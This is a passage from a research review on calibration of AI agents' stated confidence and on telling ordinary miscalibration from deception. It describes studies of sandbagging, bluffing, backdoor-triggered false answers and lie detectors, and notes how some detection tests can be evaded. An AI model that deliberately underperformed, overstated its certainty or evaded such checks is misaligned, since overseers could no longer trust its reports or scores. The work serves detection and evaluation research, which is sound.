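Halfway through the runs, mean confidence was 77%, but only 31% of runs succeeded. By the end, confidence had fallen to 65%, which was still far too high. Li and colleagues do not say which of their models these figures cover. A more serious problem is that their main prompt asked how likely the next action was to turn up relevant information, not how likely the final answer was to be right. A search can be likely to find something useful even in a run that will probably fail, so some of the 46-point gap may not be overconfidence.

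The low AUROC halfway through the task is better supported. Li and colleagues repeated the test on one model with two other prompts, which asked for the chance that the current line of work would lead to the right answer. Confidence again predicted success only weakly until near the end.

They explain this by path switching, in which an agent drops one line of search and starts another. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters with a prize-winning pupil, and then combined the clues. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four steps, then rose to 95% once it found the right man. The early figures were for searches it later gave up, so they had little bearing on the result.

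A search for phrases like "let me try a different approach" found changes of approach in 87% of runs on one benchmark, BrowseComp, with an average of 8.5 per run. This is probably an undercount, because the search missed about a quarter of the switches in a hand-checked sample. Before the last switch in a run, confidence had almost no correlation with the outcome (below 0.15 for every model and benchmark). Five steps after that switch, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5.

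Hard questions might cause both more switching and less reliable confidence, so Li and colleagues split one model's BrowseComp questions into three difficulty groups. In each group, AUROC was near chance just before the last switch and between 0.74 and 0.82 five steps later. This controls for difficulty, but the rise could also come from timing, because steps after the last switch are closer to the end of the run, when the agent has seen more evidence whether or not it has changed direction. Also, no one can know during a run whether a given switch will be the last.

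Command-line tasks offer some further support for path switching. In these tasks, an agent's early actions change files and settings, so it is harder to start again. Agents switched direction in only half of the runs, and their confidence halfway through was more informative, with AUROCs of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.78 for three models. However, the AUROCs were already between 0.66 and 0.76 a fifth of the way through, so the models may have been recognising which tasks were easy rather than judging how a particular attempt was going.

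The same problem may occur in much longer research runs. In *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), an agent based on GPT-5 spent up to a day on each of five machine-learning research problems and beat the existing methods in one of 15 runs. *ResearchGym* lists overconfidence in weak hypotheses among the agent's recurring faults, but this is based on the agent's behaviour, and its stated confidence was not measured.

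### Confidence after the run

Li and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.85 at the end of research runs, but scores were lower on some other kinds of task. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the ordinary review of finished patches scored between 0.51 and 0.58. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reports 0.485 for stated confidence on long airline customer-service tasks, which is no better than guessing. The probability of the text the agent had written scored 0.205, which means that failed runs tended to get higher probabilities than successful ones. Reversing that signal would have given 0.795.

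The difference may come from what the agent can see. A research agent that has failed to find a page confirming its answer has an obvious reason to doubt it. The reviewers of software patches could not run tests, so a wrong patch could look as good as a right one. On command-line tasks, where agents see the output of their commands, Li and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end of the task.

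Confidence scores for finished runs also need to separate successes from failures, which good calibration does not guarantee. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of judging runs that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3 had finished. One method, which used another model's token probabilities for the agent's last action, looked well calibrated but separated successes from failures little better than chance.

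In the method that King and colleagues propose, a model splits the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims, such as "the reported bug is gone" and "nothing else broke". It uses the record of the run to estimate the probability that each is true, then multiplies the probabilities. Five claims at 90% each give 59% overall, whereas a single overall judgement might have stayed near 90%. This method was the best calibrated of those they tested. It assumes that the claims are independent, just as the formula for steps assumes that the steps are.

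### Comparing failing runs with successful ones

Confidence therefore has to fall more in runs that fail than in runs that succeed to show that an agent has noticed a problem. The table compares the invented calibrated agent with results from two of the studies.

| | Change in runs that succeed | Change in runs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated agent, start to halfway | +22.5 points | −15 points |
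| Claude Opus 4.5 (Kaddour and colleagues), 25% to 75% of the run | −46 points | −38 points |
| Research agents (Li and colleagues), average of the first 70% to the last step | +15 points | −6 points |

The research agents' confidence moved in the right directions, but only once they had nearly finished. Claude's fell steeply and carried no useful warning.

Even a clear gap in confidence between successful and failed runs can mislead, because it can have several causes. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separates three: the task may be easy, the attempt may be going well, or the run may be near its end. The last matters because failing runs are often long. In three simulated environments, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.86. In two of them, it matched or beat the confidence of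 an agent trained to predict its own outcome.

There is a similar hint in Sánchez's document questions. When the folder also held irrelevant files, GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 88% of the answers it gave freely, but on only 44% of those it had to give after using up its search budget. A user who knew that the budget had run out could have learned a good deal about an answer's reliability without asking for a confidence figure.

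To test whether an agent can tell a failing attempt from a successful one, the evaluator has to hold the task and the step number constant:

1. Run each task several times. Ask for the chance that the whole task will succeed, in the same words each time.
2. Ask after fixed numbers of steps, such as 10, 20 and 40. Checkpoints at a percentage of the run are fine for research, but nobody knows where the halfway point is until the run has ended.
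3. Keep the tasks on which some runs succeeded and others failed.
4. At each checkpoint, compare successful and failing runs of the same task, and compute how often the successful one had the higher confidence. Chance is 50%.

The third step requires many tasks, because repeated runs of a task usually have the same outcome. At the 83% rate that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data, 100 tasks would leave only 17 for the comparison. The evaluator can get more usable tasks by choosing ones that the agent solves about half the time.

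Few published results meet this stricter test, which compares failing and successful attempts at the same task. Kaddour and colleagues ran each model only once per task, and the main figures from Barkan and colleagues and from Li and colleagues combine easy and hard tasks. Hathidara made the comparison with small Qwen2.5 models. After training, the agent could predict from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at distinguishing failing attempts from successful ones at the same task.

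### Evidence on late-2026 models

The models in the main studies of confidence during a run are now at least several months old, and the leading ones have since had successors. The closest test of newer models, *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), covers predictions of time instead of success. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra predicted how long they would take to do tasks in software, research and computer use. Their predictions were mostly too high, whereas people usually underestimate how long their work will take.

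This shows that new models need not share the habit, familiar in people and perhaps in older models, of underestimating how long tasks take. It does not show that they are cautious about their chances of success. An agent could expect a task to take three hours, finish in one, and be wrongly certain that the result was correct.

For newer models, these studies measured confidence in success only before a run, as in the test of GLM-5.2, or after it, as in Sánchez's document questions. All six models in Sánchez's test, including Claude Fable 5, became less accurate on questions that needed more linked look-ups. They answered every two-look-up question correctly when the folder held only relevant files, but got only between 55% and 86% of the five-look-up questions right. As discussed earlier, the confidence of two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell much less than their accuracy.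 The studies did not test whether the newest agents become less confident during runs they are about to fail.

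## Telling deception from ordinary miscalibration

An agent that reports high confidence in a run it is about to fail may have misjudged its progress, or it may be hiding its doubts. Two kinds of deception could keep confidence flat as tasks get harder. A system is bluffing if it overstates its certainty to mislead someone. It is sandbagging if it deliberately performs below its ability, for example to hide a skill that might lead its developer to restrict it. These call for different tests because bluffing distorts the confidence figures, while sandbagging distorts the accuracy figures.

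Both definitions require an intention to mislead, but some writers use the words more loosely. Kalai and colleagues, for example, use "bluffs" for guesses that models make because scoring rewards guessing, though such guesses need not be meant to mislead.

### What each explanation predicts

The predictions in this table follow from the definitions.

| | Ordinary miscalibration | Bluffing | Sandbagging |
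|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by tier | Falls as tasks get harder | Falls as tasks get harder | Below the system's ability in at least some tiers; the curve may look normal, flat or reversed |
| Stated confidence | Falls too little | Falls too little | High if the system passes off its errors as honest mistakes, low if it feigns ignorance |
| Internal confidence | Stays high, or falls without lowering the stated figure enough | Falls with accuracy | Low for answers the system got wrong on purpose, even on easy tasks |
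| Changes in incentives | Stated confidence does not depend on what a high figure would gain | Stated confidence falls when overstating it no longer pays | Accuracy rises when a low score no longer pays |

Miscalibration and bluffing predict the same curves for accuracy and stated confidence. If internal confidence stays as high as stated confidence on harder tasks, that suggests the system has misjudged its chances. If internal confidence falls, the system may be bluffing, or it may just be bad at turning its internal signals into a number. Miscalibration and bluffing predict clearly different results only when incentives change.

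Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can look like miscalibration. Suppose a model can solve 90% of both easy and hard tasks, but it fails half of the hard tasks it could solve and states 90% confidence in every answer. Its measured accuracy falls from 90% on easy tasks to 45% on hard ones, while its stated confidence stays the same. An evaluator would report 45 points of overconfidence on hard tasks, although 90% is an accurate estimate of what the model can do.

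### Performance curves in tests for malingering

Psychologists have long tested for malingering, in which a person fakes or exaggerates an impairment such as memory loss. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) describe the basic method in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*. Each question has two options, so someone who knows nothing gets about half of them right by guessing. A score far below half suggests that the person knew many of the answers and avoided them. Someone guessing on 100 questions would get fewer than 40 right only about 2% of the time.

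In laboratory studies, such tests caught 40% to 60% of malingerers and cleared about 95% of genuine performers. Most of the malingerers they missed had mixed right and wrong answers so that their total score looked like guessing.

In 1991, Frederick and Foster made cognitive impairment harder to fake by varying the difficulty of the test. Its 100 puzzles about abstract figures ranged from ones that people with real impairments could solve to ones that healthy people could only guess at. According to Orthey and colleagues, honest test-takers did gradually worse as the puzzles got harder, while malingerers did worse than chance on the easy puzzles and approached chance on the hard ones.

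A simple model explains the reversal. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the puzzles in a tier and guesses the rest. An honest person and a malingerer who avoids every answer they know would score:

honest accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 2

malingerer's accuracy = (1 − k) / 2

Suppose two people take a test of two-choice puzzles, and each knows the answers to 90% of the easiest tier, 50% of the middle tier and none of the hardest. The honest one guesses at the rest and scores about 95%, 75% and 50%. The malingerer also guesses at the rest but picks the wrong answer whenever they know the right one, and so scores about 5%, 25% and 50%. Deliberately avoiding the right answer requires knowing it, so the malingerer can do it only on the easier puzzles.

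Other malingerers respond to how hard a task looks. Orthey and colleagues describe a patient who had to remember a five-digit number and pick it out from two options after 5, 10 or 15 seconds. The task was so easy that a five-year-old scored above chance at every delay. The patient scored at chance after 5 seconds and below chance after the longer delays, which only seemed harder.

Orthey and colleagues asked students to fake red-green colour blindness while choosing between coloured squares. Among the 36 students who saw squares of varying faintness and gave a mix of right and wrong answers, 28% showed a significant link between faintness and accuracy, compared with the 5% expected from pure guessing. Some did better on the clearer squares and others did worse, so a test for feigned inability should check for unusual accuracy curves in both directions.

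The Validity Indicator Profile is a commercial test based on performance curves, with 100 picture puzzles and 78 vocabulary questions. According to Pearson, its publisher, the method compares average performance with average difficulty, and accuracy should fall as items get harder. The test can also classify responses as careless or irrelevant, so an odd curve does not automatically count as malingering.

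Gamache, in *Validity Indicator Profile resources*, reports that the picture section correctly identified 73.5% of invalid performances and 85.7% of valid ones, compared with 67.3% and 83.1% for the vocabulary section. But the invalid performances included computer-generated random answers and answers from volunteers told to fake. Among 49 patients suspected of malingering, the picture section classed only 45% as invalid and the vocabulary section only 27%. Some of those suspicions may have been mistaken, but the results suggest that instructed fakers may be easier to detect than real ones. Gamache advises against using the test alone.

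The clinical research concerns the accuracy of test-takers' answers. The test-takers did not state how confident they were, so the research does not support treating flat confidence as a sign of deceit.

The check recommended earlier, that the tested model's accuracy falls as the tiers get harder, may also help detect sandbagging. If accuracy falls for comparable models but stays level or rises for this one, the evaluator should consider sandbagging as well as a bad difficulty scale or leaked answers.

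### Underperformance in language models

Person-fit statistics apply a similar idea to language models. They start from an item response model, which predicts a system's chance P of getting each item right, and measure how surprising its actual pattern of answers is. The usual statistic, l_z, is:

l = Σ [x log P + (1 − x) log(1 − P)]

l_z = (l − expected l) / (standard deviation of l)

Here x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a system has a 90% chance on each of two easy items and a 10% chance on each of two hard ones. If it gets the easy items right and the hard ones wrong, l is −0.42 and l_z is +0.7. If it does the reverse, l is −9.21 and l_z is −6.0. Both patterns score two out of four, but an honest system is extremely unlikely to produce the second.

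Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on safety tests, using response data from 192 models. They gave models 196 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and counted refusals as correct. To simulate sandbagging, they told a model that it was under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. This made the model look safer than it was, which is different from hiding an ability. The cutoff for l_z was −0.87, and 10% of 171 ordinary models fell below it.

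The statistic worked well when the extra caution was selective. It flagged 90% of runs in which a model was more cautious only in its weakest category of harm, and 97% of runs in which a trigger phrase switched the caution on. It flagged at least 80% of selective runs for each of three wordings of the instruction. But it flagged only 35% of runs in which a model was extra cautious about everything, because uniform caution looks much like the normal behaviour of a more cautious model.

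Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to catch uniform sandbagging by comparing a model's ability, estimated from 40 items, with an earlier estimate for the same model. This flagged 84% of the uniform runs, and the two tests together caught 94% to 97% of runs of every kind. But the comparison requires a trustworthy earlier record and can't distinguish sandbagging from the effects of an ordinary model update. Each combination of wording and type of caution had only 10 or 11 runs, and a result of eight flagged runs out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

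*Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026) tested feigned inability more directly. Two 8-billion-parameter Llama models answered 2,000 ten-option exam questions honestly and then under six kinds of instruction to do badly. The table gives their accuracy and the correlation between a question's difficulty and whether the model got it right. A negative correlation means the model still did worse on harder questions.

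| Type of instruction | Accuracy, Llama 3 | Correlation, Llama 3 | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 | Correlation, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 30% | −0.57 | 33% | −0.58 |
| Standard sandbagging | 22% | −0.37 | 22% | −0.36 |
| Imitating a weaker model | 14% | −0.18 | 19% | −0.29 |
| Direct inversion | 14% | −0.12 | 18% | −0.27 |
| Two-step avoidance | 10% | +0.07 | 13% | −0.01 |
| Least likely option | 17% | −0.17 | 18% | −0.22 |

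Honest accuracy was 38% for Llama 3 and 41% for Llama 3.1. In five of the six conditions, both models' accuracy was still somewhat linked to difficulty while they underperformed. Accuracy that falls normally as tasks get harder therefore doesn't rule out sandbagging.

The link disappeared only under the two-step instruction. This happened because the models were largely ignoring the questions, rather than skilfully avoiding right answers. Llama 3 gave the same option letter for 99.9% of the questions, and Llama 3.1 did so for 87%.

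The difficulty measure was crude. Cacioli counted a question as easy or hard for each model based on whether the model got it right in a single honest attempt. The correlation therefore measures how much a model kept getting the same questions right, not how its performance changed across several levels of difficulty.

A score below chance, the classic sign of malingering, did not appear in a related experiment. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three small models to underperform in four subjects. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the 10% expected from guessing. Two models mostly did not follow the instruction. The third, Llama 3 8B, gave one of two middle letters for 58% of its answers. On physics questions whose right answer was one of those letters, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points when it was told to underperform.

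A general instruction to do badly did not make two of the models avoid right answers. When Cacioli asked them for the least likely option instead, they mostly scored well below chance, as low as 2.4%, so they could recognise and avoid right answers. For small models, a sudden preference for certain answer positions may be a better sign of sandbagging than a very low score. More capable models may underperform in subtler ways.

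These experiments did not use stated confidence to detect sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a 2025 study of ways to catch it, lists techniques based on uncertainty or calibration among those it did not investigate. The study also warns that a real sandbagging model might not think of itself as underperforming on purpose. Such a model could pass any test that depends on it recognising its own deception.

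### Evidence of bluffing

To look for bluffing, an evaluator needs some sign of doubt to compare with a confident answer. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) obtained one by asking models, in two questions, how likely each answer was to be correct, which it calls belief, and how firmly they could defend the answer if challenged, which it calls commitment. Another model read the reasoning and the answer and judged whether the answer was deceptive.

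Two of the benchmarks pressure models to mislead without telling them to say anything false. Under a neutral prompt, 22% to 57% of answers from Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash were deceptive by this measure. On a scale from 0 to 1, belief was 0.22 to 0.49 lower in the deceptive answers than in the others, but commitment was only 0.02 to 0.18 lower. The models were prepared to defend answers they rated as doubtful. In 78% of comparisons between two deceptive answers, readers said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment.

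Low belief separated deceptive answers from others with an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.88. Asad and colleagues also report scores up to 0.99, but those combine results from different instructions, including some that openly ask for false answers, which makes the task easier.

When the same models judged their answers in a new conversation, they gave the deceptive ones a mean belief of 0.16 to 0.56 and the others 0.77 to 0.81, so the original prompt alone does not explain the low belief.

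But these models reported their doubts when asked. The belief question is essentially the usual confidence question, so an ordinary confidence check would have produced low figures for many of the deceptive answers. The models bluffed in how firmly they stood behind those answers. The results are little help in understanding a system that also inflates its stated probability, which is the kind of bluffing that would produce flat confidence. They do show why the wording of the question matters, since a model that takes "How confident are you?" to mean "How firmly would you defend this?" could report high confidence on hard tasks without hiding anything.

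Asking a model how likely its answer is to be right did not expose every false answer. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly when the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger. When the trigger was a female name, a Gemma model and a Qwen model rated their false answers 84% and 87% likely to be right. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether training changed what these models treat as true, in which case they weren't lying, or taught them to give false ratings along with false answers.

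Models with no apparent reason to deceive can also state high confidence while their internal signals indicate doubt. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. It was right 70% of the time when it stated 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it stated 75%. A probe on its activations was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated figures.

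The evidence that this model was holding something back, as the paper's title suggests, is weak. Like Kale's probes, the probe had an advantage in calibration because it learned from marked answers. It was no better than stated confidence at ranking right forecasts above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758, so it may only have put the same information on a better scale. The evidence is stronger for a second model, GLM-4.5-Air, where the AUROC was 0.78 for the probe and 0.69 for stated confidence. That model's activations probably contained information missing from its stated confidence, but this doesn't show that it meant to mislead.

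Overconfident figures can also come from a fairly simple mechanism. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) traced high confidence in wrong answers to a small set of components in two 3-billion-parameter models, and found much the same components across three sets of questions. Adjusting ten of them reduced one model's expected calibration error from 0.49 to 0.11. These results look more like a general tendency to write high numbers than a decision about particular answers. They don't rule out deception, since deceptive behaviour must have a mechanism too.

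Even a model that is more confident when it is wrong may not be deceptive. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that models from four families were more confident in fabricated answers than in correct ones, with an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36. A model that can't recognise its own fabrications could produce this result without intending to deceive.

Internal confidence is also different from knowing the right answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that, in Gemma 3 27B, activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence but separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. A probe that predicts a model's confidence well may therefore reveal little about whether the model knows it is wrong.

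### Why lie detectors do not settle the question

Calling a false statement a lie requires evidence that the system believes something else. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, looked at seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to behave deceptively. They found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A detector that does not flag such models as lying may be working properly, because they may not be lying.

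Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained 13 new models whose written reasoning revealed the beliefs they were hiding. One reasoned that the user was female, chose French word endings to match, and then denied knowing the user's gender. They tested lie detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Random guessing would score 50%.

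When Cooney and colleagues told the original models to lie, detectors based on activations or token probabilities had median scores of 81% to 85%. The same detectors scored 50% to 65% on the specially trained models. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 82%, but partly because they had selected models whose reasoning revealed their deception.

Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced an answer. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles one at a time from their forecaster's prompt. In 23% of the cases where this clearly changed the forecast, the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. A detector that relies on the reasoning could miss deception in the same way.

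### How far flat confidence raises the probability of deception

Bayes' rule shows how much a finding of flat confidence should affect suspicion. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose 1% of systems are deceptive, and flat confidence appears in 60% of deceptive systems and 40% of honest ones. Then:

P(deceptive | flat) = (0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.4) = 0.006 / 0.402 ≈ 1.5%

Among 10,000 systems, 60 deceptive ones and 3,960 honest ones would have flat confidence. Because flat confidence is common in honest systems, finding it raises the probability that a system is deceptive only from 1% to about 1.5%. Even if every deceptive system had flat confidence, that probability would be 2.5%. Confidence that falls properly is also weak evidence of honesty, since it lowers the probability of deception only from 1% to 0.7%.

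The result also depends on the prior. With a 10% prior, the same finding would give a probability of 14%. Psychologists often start with a much higher prior. Pearson, for example, cites an estimate that 30% of disability cases involve feigned cognitive impairment. At that rate, an invalid result on the picture section of the Validity Indicator Profile would mean a 69% chance that the performance was invalid, compared with 5% if the prior were 1%.

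Further evidence raises the probability according to its likelihood ratio, which is the rate of a result among deceptive systems divided by its rate among honest ones. For flat confidence in this example, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The table starts from the 1.5% probability and adds one more positive result, assuming that the new test's errors are unrelated to flat confidence and that the two detectors misjudge deceptive and honest systems equally often.

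| Additional positive result | Likelihood ratio | Probability of deception |
|---|---|---|
| Activation or token-probability detector, at Cooney and colleagues' 50% to 65% | 1.0 to 1.9 | 1.5% to 2.7% |
| Judge of written reasoning, at their 82% | 4.6 | 6.5% |
| Invented test, positive for 50% of deceptive and 5% of honest systems | 10 | 13% |
| Invented test, positive for 50% of deceptive and 1% of honest systems | 50 | 43% |

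To make deception more likely than not, the additional result would have to be at least 66 times as common among deceptive systems as among honest ones. The test would therefore have to be one that honest systems almost never fail, though it could still miss many deceptive ones.

### Changing the incentives

The most promising further test is to keep the task the same and change what the system stands to gain from reporting high confidence. An honest estimate of its chance of being right should not depend on that gain.

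*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) provides a design that an evaluator can adapt. The model answers or declines each question and states its confidence. As in the scoring described earlier, errors carry a stated penalty and declining scores zero. Only the penalty changes between runs. As it rises, an honest system should decline more often but give the same confidence in the same answer. The evaluator also needs the system's confidence on declined questions, because the questions the system still answers under a high penalty will tend to be those it is surer of.

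A test for bluffing has to vary the reward for sounding sure. In one condition, the user might accept an answer only if its stated confidence is above 80%. In the other, the Brier score could set the penalty. If a system privately believes it has a probability p of being right and states c, its expected penalty is:

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

The expected penalty is lowest when the system's stated confidence, c, equals the chance it gives itself of being right, p. A system that gives itself a 40% chance expects a penalty of 0.24 if it says 40%, and 0.49 if it says 90%. It therefore has a reason to be truthful in this condition and to overstate its confidence in the other.

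A drop in stated confidence under the Brier score would be consistent with bluffing, but it could also be a response to the prompt's wording. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), GPT-OSS-20B hedged in 13% to 17% of its answers when the prompt praised caution. When the prompt praised competence, it hedged in 4%, and its confident wrong answers rose from four to eight. Each condition had only 24 runs at each of two reasoning levels, but the model could easily have been following a hint about style.

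The evaluator can control for this by keeping the wording nearly identical and reversing who benefits:

1. Choose hard tasks on which the system's stated confidence is far above its accuracy. Record one answer to each and use that answer in every condition.
2. Give the system a goal that a high confidence figure would help. In a matched prompt, make the same figure harm that goal.
3. Compare stated confidence in the two conditions. A system reacting to style should respond similarly to both, while one that bluffs should state more confidence when it helps.
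4. Measure internal confidence as well, if possible. Low internal confidence in both conditions, with a stated figure that rises only when overstating pays, would be the strongest sign of bluffing.
5. Run the same test on many ordinary models to see how often they produce this pattern.

The last step estimates the rate that matters most in the Bayes calculation, which is how often honest systems show the pattern. If few ordinary models are deceptive, the share of ordinary models that show the pattern is a rough upper limit on that rate. This step doesn't measure how many deceptive systems the test misses, and a system that suspects it is being tested may report the same confidence in both conditions.

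To test for sandbagging, the evaluator can make a high score benefit the model instead of a low one and see whether its accuracy changes. Changing the format of the questions can also help. One of Cooney and colleagues' models did badly on mathematics questions in English but normally in any other language. Translating the questions would not help a model that couldn't do the mathematics.

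## Repairing flat confidence

If flat confidence seems to be ordinary miscalibration, there are several ways to repair it. The cheapest leaves the system alone and converts its confidence figures with a formula:

new confidence = sigmoid(a × log(c / (1 − c)) + b)

Here c is the original confidence. Platt scaling fits a scale a and a shift b to answers already marked right or wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that temperature scaling is the special case in which b is zero. The temperature T is then 1/a.

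Suppose a system states 90% confidence on every task in three equally sized tiers, where its accuracy is 90%, 60% and 30%. The table compares one formula for all tasks with a separate correction for each tier.

| | Easy | Middle | Hard | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% | 30% | | | |
| Original confidence | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| One formula for all tasks | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
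| Correction by tier | 90% | 60% | 30% | 0 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

The single formula corrects the average, but confidence stays as flat as before. The formula's only input is the confidence figure, so an easy task and a hard task with the same figure get the same corrected figure.

If confidence does fall slightly as tasks get harder, Platt scaling can stretch the difference. With a = 6.8 and b = −14.5, it turns 92%, 90% and 88% into about 89%, 61% and 28%. This works only if the small differences are consistent, because any easy task on which the system said 88% would also come out at 28%. Temperature scaling can't make this correction, because it keeps every figure above 50% above 50%. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives an extreme example from medical exam questions, where the best temperature, about 48, squeezed stated figures between 50% and 100% into a band from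 50% to 62% without changing their order.

Rescaling still helps someone who needs confidence to be right on average. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of language models as content moderators, found that rescaling with one fitted temperature cut the expected calibration error of internal confidence by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The rescaling left the risk-coverage curve unchanged, so it did not make confidence more useful for deciding which cases to pass to a person.

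Rescaling earlier in the calculation is an exception. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, adjusted the token probabilities before combining them into a confidence figure for each meaning. This improved both discrimination and calibration. Discrimination could improve because combining the adjusted probabilities can change the order of the figures.

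### Correcting each group separately

To correct confidence by difficulty tier, we have to know the tier of every new task, but most of the difficulty scales used in testing are unavailable after deployment. For example, a scale may rate questions by how a pool of other models performs on them, but nobody has run those models on a question that a user has just typed. The correction therefore has to use something observable that correlates with difficulty.

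Topic is an obvious way to group questions for recalibration. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) points out that a score with perfect average calibration could be too high for academic citations and too low for state capitals. It therefore requires calibration within each of many groups, which may overlap. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) instead finds the groups automatically, using a decision tree that sorts questions by the model's activations, and then recalibrates each group.

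Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, added groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim. Their procedure finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest error, weighted by how common that combination is. It then replaces the confidence there with the observed accuracy and repeats until the remaining errors are small.

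In one example, answers about computer security looked well calibrated after correction by topic, with 76% confidence and 75% accuracy. But accuracy was only 50% when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and 91% otherwise. The percentages imply a sample of just 87 answers, but on four benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, correcting by reasoning group as well as topic lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15% compared with correcting by topic alone.

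Fedorova and colleagues did not test difficulty tiers, though weighing several answers is plausibly a sign that a question is hard for the model. The method also needs marked answers from tasks like those it will be used on. A correction learned on trivia may make the confidence figures worse when applied to politics.

### Asking for confidence without an answer

Changing the question takes even less work than fitting a correction. Xu and colleagues proposed answer-free confidence estimation, in which the model sees ten questions and estimates how many it could answer correctly, without answering any. It then answers them in response to a separate request. They tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on physics, chemistry and biology questions, using the MMLU exam for high-school and college level and the GPQA science test for expert level.

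The published GPT-4o results include mean confidence and accuracy for each subject and level. The table shows how far confidence and accuracy each fell from high-school to expert questions, and the ratio of the two falls. In the comparison method, the model answered the ten questions and then estimated its score in the same reply.

| Subject | Method | Fall in confidence | Fall in accuracy | Ratio |
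|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Answers first | 16 points | 33 points | 0.48 |
| Physics | Answer-free | 30 points | 32 points | 0.94 |
| Chemistry | Answers first | 23 points | 42 points | 0.56 |
| Chemistry | Answer-free | 38 points | 44 points | 0.87 |
| Biology | Answers first | 20 points | 36 points | 0.54 |
| Biology | Answer-free | 27 points | 29 points | 0.92 |

That is a large improvement for a change of wording. Confidence was still too high, by 15 points on high-school physics and 17 on expert physics. When Xu and colleagues put five questions in each prompt instead of ten, the slope was still better in physics and biology, but in chemistry both methods had a ratio of 0.82.

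GPT-4o's confidence also did not fall on harder questions when it gave each answer and its confidence together. Between an easier and a harder set of 100 open-ended questions each, its accuracy fell from 74% to 31% while its confidence rose from 77% to 87%. With the answer-free method, accuracy fell from 74% on the easier set to 36% on the harder one, and confidence fell from 75% to 25%. The model was therefore somewhat underconfident on the harder set instead of badly overconfident.

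The other two models, Llama and Claude, benefited less. Xu and colleagues describe these models' confidence as relatively flat regardless of accuracy. The method reduced their ECE on expert questions, but on college biology, where both got about 90% right, it raised ECE from 0.01 to 0.17 for Llama and from 0.04 to 0.17 for Claude. This suggests that part of the gain on hard questions came from lower confidence on easy and hard questions alike.

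All three models are from 2024, so the result may not carry over to newer ones. Kale later compared GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that confidence stated after the answer was usually better. A user also can't tell from a single estimate for ten questions which answers to check.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can instead train the model to state better figures. Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives them no reason to report doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

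reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here q is the stated confidence, and "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is:

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true probability of being right, q = p, as with the Brier penalty in the test for bluffing. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

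The reward for correctness is essential. With the confidence penalty alone, a model with a 40% chance of being right would score −0.24 on average if it reported 40% confidence, but it could score zero, the maximum, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues also show that a logarithmic penalty would not work in place of the squared one, because it can grow without limit. Even with the reward for correctness, an honest answer with a 40% chance of being right would then score 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27 on average, still worse than the zero for a deliberate error.

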